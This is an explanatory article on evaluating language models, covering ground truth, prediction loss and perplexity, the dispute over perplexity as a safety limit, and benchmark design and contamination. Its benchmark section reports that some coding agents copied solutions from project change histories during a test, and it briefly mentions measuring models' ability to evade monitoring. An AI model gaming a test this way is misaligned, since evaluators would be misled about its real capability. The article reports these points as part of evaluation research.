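# Evaluating language models in training and in deployment: what can be measured with and without ground truth

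## What counts as ground truth, and when is it available?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Evaluation means measuring how good the model is, at any stage of training or after release. During training, the developer usually has something to check the model's output against, such as the actual next token of a document or a test that code must pass. After release, users ask questions whose right answers nobody has written down. This division is rough, since some training tasks have no right answer and some deployed products get a reliable check on every reply.

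Ground truth is the correct label or outcome for an output, and it must come from a source other than the model under evaluation or whatever is grading that model. The term comes from remote sensing, where since the 1960s it has meant a measurement taken on the ground rather than an interpretation of data collected from a distance (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026, *Position*).

### An average over a stated mix of inputs

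A result such as "84% correct" is an estimate of an average. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions on a test as a random draw from a much larger population of questions that nobody sees in full. The score on one question is *s* = *x* + *ε*, where *x* is the average score the model would get if it answered that question many times, and *ε* is the random difference between one answer's score and that average. The evaluator uses the test average to estimate *μ*, the mean of *x* over the whole population.

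A model's accuracy therefore depends on the set of questions used to measure it. Its accuracy on school arithmetic differs from its accuracy on tax law, and any combined figure depends on the proportion of questions from each.

An average score is meaningful only once the inputs, the system tested, the scoring rule and the source of truth are settled. For example, *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real coding tasks from GitHub. The inputs are the 500 task descriptions. The system includes the model, the software that lets it run commands, a limit on how much text it can take in, and a block on internet access while it works. The source of truth is a set of executable tests for each task, and the scoring rule counts a run that times out as a failure.

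The scoring rule and the source of truth can vary separately, though people tend to merge them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a report on open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes two rules tried on the same code tests. One scored a program by the share of tests it passed, and the other gave 1 for passing all of them and 0 otherwise. A program that passes nine of ten tests scores 0.9 under the first rule and 0 under the second.

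### Where the truth comes from

The easiest ground truth to obtain is the next token in a document, because the text already contains it and nobody has to label anything. This let the K2-Horizon team train four of its models on a corpus of 22 trillion tokens. If a web page claims that coffee cures depression, "depression" is the correct continuation of "coffee cures", whether or not the claim is true. The text can also be model-generated, as were about 10 trillion of the tokens the team prepared.

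A reference answer is a stored answer, usually written by a person, that a program or grader compares with the model's output. For math problems, the Olmo 3 team's program cleans up the model's final answer and uses algebra software to decide whether it equals the stored one. Stored answers can be wrong, and some labels called ground truth come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports both problems in its own data. One of its benchmarks covers 54 directories of code. People scored 15 of them, and the researchers tuned a model until it came within 0.3 of those scores on average, then had it label the other 39. For those 39, "agreement with ground truth" means agreement with another model. A second set of labels did come from human contract reviewers, but the software that loaded them flipped some of the decisions.

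With an executable test, the evaluator runs the model's code and checks whether it passes. The result is objective, but the tests themselves may be flawed, because a person or a model had to write them. For several of its coding datasets, the Olmo 3 team had a model write both a solution and test cases, kept the problems where the solution passed more than 80% of the tests, and removed the tests that solution failed.

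Many questions have no such check, so an expert has to answer them. For example, a radiologist marks a scan as healthy or not, or a contract reviewer decides whether a clause breaks a rule. Högberg and colleagues point out that radiologists disagree with one another, and that the same radiologist can read the same case differently on another occasion.

When an evaluator asks a person which of two replies is better, the answer shows which one that person prefers, but not necessarily which one is correct. The results also depend on who is asked. In OpenAI's early work on training from human preferences, about 40 contractors supplied the judgments, and the researchers warned that this group did not represent everyone who would use the model.

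Finally, ground truth sometimes comes from later events. An election result shows whether a model's forecast was right, and a biopsy some weeks later can show whether a mole the model classified as harmless really was. Such outcomes can be excellent evidence, but they arrive late and often for only some of the cases.

### Facts and judgments

The next token, the result of a test run and the later outcome are facts, while a preference is a judgment. A reference answer can be a fact, such as the date of a treaty, or a judgment, such as someone's idea of a good summary. An expert's label is usually a judgment about a fact, so it can be wrong, as when a radiologist is mistaken about whether a patient has a tumor.

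Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give this a form borrowed from survey research. The label that a person assigns equals the item's true value plus an error, and the error has three parts:

- Difficulty of the item. An ambiguous claim can mislead even careful annotators, and it can mislead all of them in the same direction.
- Stable tendencies of the annotator. Someone without medical knowledge may mark a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures as false every time.
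- Passing lapses. A tired annotator correctly accepts that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, and later rejects the same claim.

More labels per item help with the third part, and with the second if the annotators differ enough. They do little for the first, because averaging does not remove a mistake that all the annotators share.

All of this assumes that each item has one true value. For hate speech or the tone of a message, Chew and colleagues allow the true value to differ from person to person. If it does differ, a majority vote discards some of what the evaluator set out to measure. Within one dataset, *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) uses the majority label as a stand-in for truth where annotators mostly agree. Where they don't, it scores the model by how closely the model's probabilities match the spread of human answers.

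Högberg and colleagues argue that people construct every ground truth, including those from instruments. In one of their examples, researchers trained a classifier of Martian terrain that reached 74% accuracy with 14 terrain types. When they regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser types, a newly trained classifier reached 92%. In another example, the compilers of a well-known mushroom dataset grouped species of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones, and no record survives of which species were unknown.

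The argument shows that somebody chooses the question and that the choice can change the score a lot. It is weaker evidence against a distinction between facts and judgments. Once the 14 terrain types or the test cases are fixed, a preference still depends on whom one asks, while the result of a test run does not.

### What each stage of training labels

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and the token that actually follows is the label.

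Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on a much smaller set of demonstrations, each a request paired with a response worth imitating. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes it as shaping how the model responds more than adding new ability. The demonstration is the label, so the developer knows exactly which tokens the model should produce but may not know whether they are right. The K2-Horizon team trained its largest model on 280 billion tokens of model-written demonstrations without filtering them for correctness, then trained it on only the correct ones for a final 50 billion tokens.

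In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response is given a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-reward behavior more likely. No one supplies an ideal response, so what the model learns depends on where the reward comes from. The reward can come from a verifier, which is a program that checks the output by rule, or from a second model. The second model can be a reward model, which learns from comparisons between responses, or a model grader, which is a language model that the developer asks for a score.

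Developers differ on whether to train on tasks that a program can't check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using only prompts whose responses a program could check, to avoid training a reward model whose noise might overwhelm the signal. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes using rule-based checkers for logic and code, and a model for tasks without a check. That model estimates how likely each response is to beat a fixed reference response.

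Some developers add preference tuning, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. For its reasoning model, the Olmo 3 team took the "better" response from a large model and the "worse" one from a much smaller model of the same family, so the label rests on the assumption that the larger model responds better, rather than on human judgment. The order of the training stages also varies. The Olmo 3 team fine-tuned on demonstrations first and did reinforcement learning last, while the K2-Horizon team reversed that order for its largest model.

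After a model is released, labels are no longer available by default, because nothing in an exchange between a user and the model marks the reply as right or wrong.

### Truth on both sides of release

The stage of a model's life and the availability of truth are therefore two separate questions, and all four combinations occur.

| | Ground truth available | Ground truth missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | The model writes code for an exercise, and a program runs it against tests. | The model answers an open-ended chat prompt, and a model grader scores it from 0 to 1 with nothing to compare it to. |
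| **Deployment** | An application needs replies in a strict data format, and a parser checks each one. | A pregnant woman asks a health assistant about a symptom, and no clinician reviews the reply. |

Both training examples come from the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, which used five kinds of reward: a match with a stored math answer, code tests, rule checks on instructions such as formatting constraints, a model grader with a reference answer, and a model grader without one. More generally, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how checkable rewards worked well in mathematics and coding, and how that success made it clear that many open-ended tasks can't be graded by a program.

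The ground truth available in deployment often covers only narrow properties of a reply. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) notes that the checks a developer runs before release, for valid data format or citation form, can also run on live traffic. These checks catch every malformed reply, but they don't detect false statements in well-formed ones.

*MATRI* (2026), which describes a multilingual maternal health assistant, gives a real example of the last cell. Each week, reviewers read a filtered selection of live conversations, looking for missed emergencies, needless escalation and calculation errors. The team used the results to find and fix recurring failures. It did not compute an accuracy or safety rate from them or treat the reviewers' risk labels as a clinician's verdict. This caution seems right, because a search for failures can show which kinds occur without showing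 how common they are.

Ground truth is much scarcer in the bottom row, mostly because users choose the inputs there and don't limit themselves to problems with known answers. During training, a developer can use only problems that come with an answer, as the Mellum 2 team did.

### Held-out sets and distribution shift

Answers are not enough to evaluate a model that has already seen them. Developers therefore typically keep a held-out set of labeled examples out of training and use it to measure performance on unseen cases. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the one simple trick on which machine learning depends. In Hardt's account, developers can do anything they like with the training data, then rank the models on the test data.

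Keeping training data separate from test data takes work. The Olmo 3 team searched its fine-tuning and reinforcement learning data for overlap with its test questions. It removed training examples that shared at least half of a test item's eight-token sequences, with some exceptions for stock phrases. It also did not run several benchmarks until after release, which kept them from influencing its design choices. The same problem arises with logs from a live product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) drew both training and test conversations from user traffic and kept the two sets completely separate.

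If the examples in a held-out set are independent draws from some population, the score on them is a good estimate of the score on that population. *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* (2026) notes that benchmarks consist of a fixed set of tasks, which makes it hard to reason about anything beyond those tasks. Users' requests may differ from the test examples.

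A difference between the mix of inputs in the test and the mix in use is called distribution shift, and simple arithmetic shows what it does. Suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. The test is 80% easy:

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%

After release, only 40% of the questions are easy:

0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 60% = 72%

The score falls by 12 points because the share of easy questions drops from 80% to 40% and the model does 30 points worse on hard ones. This happens even though the model has not changed, no test answer has leaked, and every label is correct. A larger test with the same 80/20 mix, even one with a million questions, would only have made the 84% estimate more precise.

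The shift can also change which model scores highest. Suppose a second model answers 80% of easy questions and 75% of hard ones correctly. It scores 79% on the test, 5 points below the first model, but 77% on the live traffic, 5 points above it.

An evaluator who knows the live mix can correct for this by reweighting the test scores, as in the second line of arithmetic. This requires sorting live questions into easy and hard, but not knowing their answers. It also assumes that the model still scores 90% and 60% on the two groups, which may not hold because live inputs can differ from test inputs in ways that the grouping misses.

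*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 opening requests from real coding-assistant sessions with the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the user stated the problem and little or nothing else, while only 7% of the benchmark descriptions were that bare. The researchers then rewrote the descriptions of 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, without changing the underlying tasks or their accepted fixes, and ran seven models on both versions. Every model scored lower on the rewritten versions, by 4 to 8 points and by 6.4 on average. MiMo V2.5 Pro went from 0.6 points behind DeepSeek V4 Flash to 2.4 points ahead, although gaps this small are not far above the variation between repeated runs.

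Reweighting by type of task would not have predicted this drop, since the tasks were the same but the requests contained less information. For bug fixes, stating what the program should do instead made a difference of about 8 points. The drop may be larger than what users experience, because Kim and colleagues kept only the first message of each session, and users can send follow-up messages.

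## What does prediction loss show during training?

In pretraining, the label for each prediction is the next token in the text, so a passage of 1,000 tokens gives the developer 999 predictions to score. For each prediction, the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the developer looks up the probability it gave to the token that came next. Prediction loss is an average computed from those probabilities.

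### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

For a single token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true token. If the model was certain and right, the loss is 0. If it gave the true token a 1% chance, the loss is 4.6, and as *p* approaches zero the loss grows without limit. Cross-entropy loss is the average over a text of *n* tokens:

*L* = −(1/*n*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

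Perplexity is the same quantity on a different scale:

perplexity = e^*L*

Suppose a text has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The three losses are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, so *L* is 1.386 and the perplexity is e^1.386 = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

With logarithms to base 2, the same three losses are 1, 2 and 3 bits, or 6 bits in total. An ideal compression program using the model's predictions would need about that many bits to store the text. This is why Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats training a predictor and training a compressor as the same thing.

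Perplexity has an awkward dependence on how a model cuts text into tokens. Say the three tokens above cover 12 bytes of text. A second model cuts the same 12 bytes into six tokens and gives each a probability of 0.5. It also needs 6 bits, so it predicts the text exactly as well, but its perplexity is 2 instead of 4. Bits per byte removes the problem by dividing by the length of the raw text:

bits per byte = total loss in bits / number of bytes

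Both models score 6/12 = 0.5.

Even after these conversions, the result depends on which text the evaluator chose. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) objected in *Paloma* that evaluations usually report one perplexity for held-out data that mixes many kinds of language. A model can improve on this average by getting much better at predicting code and slightly worse at predicting a rarer kind of text. Their benchmark measures how well a model fits each of 546 domains.

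### What developers use validation loss for

A model can lower its loss on the training text by memorizing it. Developers therefore also compute the loss on held-out text, which they call validation loss, and look at the gap:

gap = validation loss − training loss

A growing gap between training loss and loss on held-out text is the usual sign of overfitting. The risk is smaller when developers train a model on each document only once, because every batch is new to the model. The risk becomes serious when developers run short of good text and repeat what they have.

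*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) shows that training loss can favor a model that predicts new text less well. Min trained models of 153 million to 1.5 billion parameters, most of them repeatedly on the same 1 billion tokens, and measured validation loss on a fixed set of 100 million other tokens. When the largest model was trained with batches of 512 text sequences per weight update, its training loss eventually fell below that of the same model trained with batches of 64. But its validation loss stayed higher than with batches of 64 and eventually started to rise.

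Min also used validation loss to decide when to stop training. With batches of 512, the loss was lowest after 8 passes over the data, at 3.124 (a perplexity of about 22.7). With batches of 64, it was lowest after 20 passes, at 2.977 (a perplexity of about 19.6). Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. They can also use validation loss to choose between small variations in training method. For the larger batches, reshuffling the documents and packing them into new sequences on every pass lowered the loss from 3.124 to 3.064.

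Repeatedly choosing by validation loss makes the validation set somewhat less independent, since the lowest of many noisy losses is likely to be a little low by chance. Min kept a test set of documents separate from the training and validation sets. The large validation set helps too. Two earlier studies of repeated data used 4 million and 10 million tokens.

Developers also use loss to forecast runs they haven't paid for yet. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, start from a standard formula:

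*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to finished runs. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the data grows. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict every next word. Qin and her coauthors estimate *E* at 1.35, with a 95% interval from 1.0 to 1.6.

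They then extended the formula to cover repeated and paraphrased text, fitted it only on models of 14 and 30 million parameters, and predicted the losses of models 2 to 20 times larger than any in the fit. The typical error was about 8% of the loss, which is good enough to plan a training run. But 8% of a loss of 3 is 0.24, more than the difference in loss between Min's two batch sizes, so such a forecast can't replace training at both sizes.

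### Does lower loss mean better answers?

Developers try to lower validation loss in the hope that a model that predicts text better will also answer questions better. Recent evidence for this is strong in one setting and weaker in others.

Strong evidence that validation loss tracks benchmark accuracy comes from an experiment by Qin and colleagues. They trained models of 14 to 600 million parameters on fresh text, repeated text, or text mixed with machine-written paraphrases. They then plotted each model's average accuracy on five benchmarks, including HellaSwag (choosing a plausible ending) and the reading test RACE, against its validation loss in bits per byte. All the runs fell on a single curve, so models with the same loss had about the same accuracy, regardless of their size or training data.

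Models this small score close to chance on harder tests such as GSM8K, a set of school math problems. On those tests, the researchers instead measured each model's prediction loss on the correct answer, in bits per byte, and again found one curve. This result is less impressive than the first because it compares one prediction loss with another. Both results come from models that had only been pretrained and that shared an architecture and a source of text.

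Fine-tuning can break the link. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters while varying one setting, weight decay, which shrinks the model's weights slightly at every step. They then fine-tuned each model on a range of tasks. Here are the losses for one 1-billion-parameter model that they trained on 140 tokens per parameter:

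| Weight decay | Validation loss after pretraining | Perplexity | Accuracy on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (the usual default) | 2.6088 | 13.6 | lowest of the three |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | 13.7 | highest of the three |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | 15.0 | above the default |

A developer who picked the checkpoint by loss would have picked the worst starting point for fine-tuning. Han and colleagues also found that some models with similar losses performed differently after fine-tuning, in three of the five groups of models they trained.

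These findings are compatible with the single curve. Qin and colleagues tested their models before any fine-tuning, and they chose the weight decay that gave the lowest validation loss, so they never compared good and bad values of it. In Han's experiment, lower loss still tended to go with better results, although each group had at most ten models. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that for very large models trained for a very long time, a much lower loss may matter more than adapting more easily.

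Another difficulty is that task scores fluctuate during training. *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (Nishida, Isonuma and Oda, 2025) tracked seven models of 150 million to 13 billion parameters as they trained on about 2.1 trillion tokens of Japanese, English and code. Scores rose over the long run in most of the nine task categories, but they fluctuated between checkpoints in every category except translation. Over the last fifth of training, the largest model averaged 50.7% on multiple-choice questions, with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. The larger models were not consistently more stable than the smaller ones.

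The questions were the same every time, so these swings don't come from differences in test difficulty. Nishida and colleagues found that the model kept switching between right and wrong answers on many individual questions, even late in training. Averaging the weights of several neighboring checkpoints made the scores steadier and slightly higher. Without averaging or a similar step, a developer who keeps the checkpoint with the best task score is choosing it partly because of random variation.

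### How loss can rise while accuracy improves

This is partly because accuracy and loss depend on probabilities in different ways. On a multiple-choice question, evaluators often count the listed option that the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Accuracy then depends only on which option ranks first, whereas loss depends only on the probability of the correct option.

Take a question with two options, at two checkpoints:

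| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Probability of the wrong option | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Loss on the right option | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Model's answer | wrong | right |

The loss got worse because the right option became less likely, but the answer became correct because the wrong option's probability fell even more. The remaining probability, 0.35 at first and 0.70 later, belongs to text that isn't one of the options, such as a different phrasing, and the comparison ignores it. If this happens on many questions in a test, the model's accuracy rises while its loss gets worse.

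The loss can also fall while the answer stays wrong. If the probability of the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.40 and that of the wrong one from 0.35 to 0.45, the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.92, but the model still picks the wrong option. When two options are nearly equally likely, a tiny change in either probability can flip the answer, which would produce the kind of switching that Nishida and colleagues saw.

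A rise in validation loss late in training is a good reason to check the model's task scores, but it doesn't prove that they have dropped.

### Why loss says little after fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can still compute the loss, because each demonstration contains a definite next token, but the loss is less informative than it is on web text. Suppose the request is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the stored response is "Canberra." A model that would have replied "The capital of Australia is Canberra" gives a low probability to "Canberra" as the first word, so its loss is high even though its answer would have been correct. Web text could also have been worded in other ways, but there the aim is to match how people write, whereas a person asking a question usually doesn't care which correct wording they get.

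In reinforcement learning, the model writes the text itself, and a reward takes the place of the true next token. Loss can still be measured on web text, but it isn't much help, because a model that has learned to answer as an assistant may be worse at continuing a forum argument, and that wouldn't matter for its use as an assistant.

After release, there is no document that contains the true reply to a user's request. The developer can still compute the perplexity of the model's reply, but this only measures how probable the reply was under the model that wrote it. If a model invents a date for a treaty and gives each token of the date a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the date is 1.11, close to the minimum of 1, even though the date is false. The user's next message is a real continuation, but a low loss on it would only show that the model can predict what users tend to type.

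### The dispute over perplexity as a yardstick

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal perplexity figures and argued that AI developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. Under his proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on prediction loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

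*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports OpenAI's measurements of log-perplexity, another name for the loss *L*, for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested the base version of each model, as it stood after pretraining, on a fixed held-out set drawn from OpenAI's own code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70.

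*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis from the evaluation organization METR, fits two straight lines to the loss data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made the broader proposal that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with proof of adequate safeguards before each step up. They suggested Pachocki's measure as the yardstick (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

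Perplexity doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does when models answer nearly every question, and it provides a single measure for comparing models made years apart. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) is skeptical of relying on perplexity alone but grants that it has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks became obsolete.

Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that scores are hard to compare because they vary with the tokenizer and dataset. He also relayed a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Using bits per byte would correct for differences between tokenizers. The dataset is a harder problem, because outsiders can't run their own models on OpenAI's private code, and newer models may do better on code simply because developers now train them on more of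 it.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the perplexity of 19 models with downloadable weights on web text, code and a miscellaneous mix, all written after the models' training data ended. Results on the three were strongly correlated, and the choice among them made little difference to the main finding. These results make it less likely that code alone explains OpenAI's curve, but they can't rule that out for models Ivanov couldn't test.

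The more serious objection to using perplexity as a limit is that it misses everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this the first of three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, published Anthropic's own loss curve in the same article and called loss an excellent research tool.

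凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's examples. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a composite measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Similarly, Mowshowitz observed that OpenAI's own chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was plainly a far better model.

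To estimate how much progress perplexity doesn't capture, Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its base model's perplexity and its release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of that rate remained with perplexity held constant (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If this result applies to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve their rate of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that it does, and a real cap would probably shift more effort to the later stages of training, so progress would slow even less.

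Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily cheat by changing the training to make the loss look worse without making the model less capable. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it gives some true tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be as capable as you like. Developers have no reason to do this during ordinary training, since they want the loss to be low, but a limit on loss would give them one.

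The third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies toward reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would track pretraining loss and three other things: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki had also allowed for other measurements, so their views are closer than the exchange might suggest. But all three of Kaplan's additions require tests of a finished model. Someone has to choose the tasks for those tests and decide what counts as success, which are problems that perplexity was supposed to avoid.

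## What can a benchmark with known answers measure?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, each with a stored answer or a set of tests, plus a rule that turns a model's responses into a score. Prediction loss takes its answers from the text itself, but somebody has to choose a benchmark's tasks and supply the answers. The meaning of the score depends on how well they do this.

### Building a benchmark

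Designers start by defining the ability they want to measure. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent (a model with tools such as a code runner) can carry out well-posed research calculations in theoretical physics without human hints. This is much narrower than "doing physics", and the benchmark deliberately excludes important open problems.

Benchmark designers then need a sample of problems. Nobody has a list of all research calculations to sample from at random, so the team asked experts for problems related to current research, with hard-to-guess answers and no published solutions. Contributors often changed the parameters of a problem from one of their own recent papers. The mix of the 50 problems depends partly on which experts the organizers knew.

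Benchmark designers disagree about whether to leave out easy problems. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that agents could already solve because they wanted a representative set. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, reports scores on a "hard subset" of the physics benchmark CritPt. The subset leaves out 30 of the 70 problems because seven leading models had solved them in all five attempts. A hard subset separates the best models more clearly, but its score doesn't estimate how often a model solves problems from the full set.

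A benchmark can mark a correct answer wrong if its grading program doesn't recognize the form it's written in. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a PHYBench problem that asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight *P*. A model answered *P*/(3√6) and got no credit, although the stored answer, √6*P*/18, is the same quantity.

Chandra and colleagues avoided most of this trouble by asking for numbers. One contributor asked for a formula for the rate at which axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a material. The team added values for the mass, velocity and other quantities, so the agent had to return numbers that a program could compare. Even then, a check after the final runs turned up two prompts that did not fully specify a convention, and the team had to accept more than one answer.

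### How the scoring rule changes the result

Suppose a model tries every question four times, and each attempt independently has a 70% chance of being right. Its average accuracy is 70%. If the evaluator counts a question as solved when at least one of the four attempts is right, a rule known as pass@4, the score is 1 − 0.3⁴ ≈ 99%. If all four must be right, the score is 0.7⁴ ≈ 24%.

Which rule makes sense depends on how the model is used. A programmer who can test every attempt cares about the 99%, while a company that runs the model unattended may care more about the 24%.

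*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of rule to 544 simple prompts, grouped in families of four. One task was to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a whole family. This drop is roughly what the single-try scores imply, so it does not by itself show a new weakness. Four independent tries at 96% would all succeed 85% of the time, and four at 98% would all succeed 92% of the time.

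The scoring rule also determines whether guessing pays. Under plain accuracy, a wrong answer costs no more than "I don't know", so a model should always guess. AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions from Artificial Analysis, counts wrong answers separately from refusals to answer. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. Here are two invented models:

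| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Wrong | 1,200 | 330 |
| Declined to answer | 300 | 1,320 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 45% |
| Hallucination rate | 80% | 20% |
| Correct minus wrong | 300 | 1,020 |

Model A answers slightly more questions correctly, through either greater knowledge or good guessing, but a user who can't check the answers is probably better off with Model B. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, guessing raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. Artificial Analysis's overall index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the absence of hallucination 5%. With those weights, Model A gets 6 of the 15 available points and Model B gets 8.5. Other weights could put Model A ahead, and facts about the models can't determine which weights are right.

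### Sampling error

If a benchmark's questions are independent draws from a larger population, the standard error of an accuracy *p* measured on *n* questions is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 80% on 500 questions has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors (about 3.5 points) each way, from 76.5% to 83.5%. Halving that margin would take 2,000 questions.

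The formula works badly for small tests and extreme scores. The best agent in Chandra and colleagues' evaluation, built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems. The formula gives 98% plus or minus 3.9 points, a range that extends above 100%. An exact binomial calculation gives about 89% to just under 100%.

A standard error calculated as if the questions were independent is too small when they resemble one another. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 software projects. A model that knows one of those projects well will do better on all of that project's tasks, so the uncertainty about performance on other projects is larger than it would be with 500 independent tasks.

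Running the test several times helps with a different source of error, the randomness in the model's answers. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once, so their scores include some of this randomness. But repeating the same 50 problems, even a hundred times, would not show how well the agent does on a different 50.

The error bar also doesn't account for leaked questions, faulty answers or tests, repeated selection on the same test, or a score that measures the wrong thing.

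### Test items in the training data

A model trained on a question and its answer may reproduce the answer from memory instead of working it out. This risk is especially high for SWE-bench Verified, because its tasks and their accepted fixes come from public code that many model developers use for training.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company noticed the problem in its own models. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, which involved the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had probably added such a parameter around version 4.1.

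OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. Another model judged how much task-specific detail their answers contained. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording for some tasks. Given only a task's ID, Gemini produced the corrected line of code and its line numbers.

This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks. It doesn't show how many points the exposure added to their scores, although OpenAI also found that models were more likely to succeed on tasks they had seen.

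The usual way to keep test questions out of training data is to use questions that have never been public. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-Omniscience, it removed the 600 questions it had published with the first version. Developers can also filter known test items out of their training data, which is easier if the benchmark's files contain a unique marker string. Even new questions can leak. Some of the physicists who wrote problems for TheoPhysEval had used AI tools to help solve them, so Chandra and colleagues could not rule out a leak. Their paper also prints all 50 problems, so the set will be less useful for testing future models.

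Agents can also find answers during the test itself. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis dropped the harder SWE-Bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group guards against this when it runs the benchmark of that name by blocking network access and deleting all project history later than the reported problem.

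### Wrong reference answers

If 5% of a benchmark's stored answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 95%. Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the responses marked wrong.

Making a test hard can make this much worse. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors described Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions, in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts wrote questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool. The organizers wanted questions that current models would fail.

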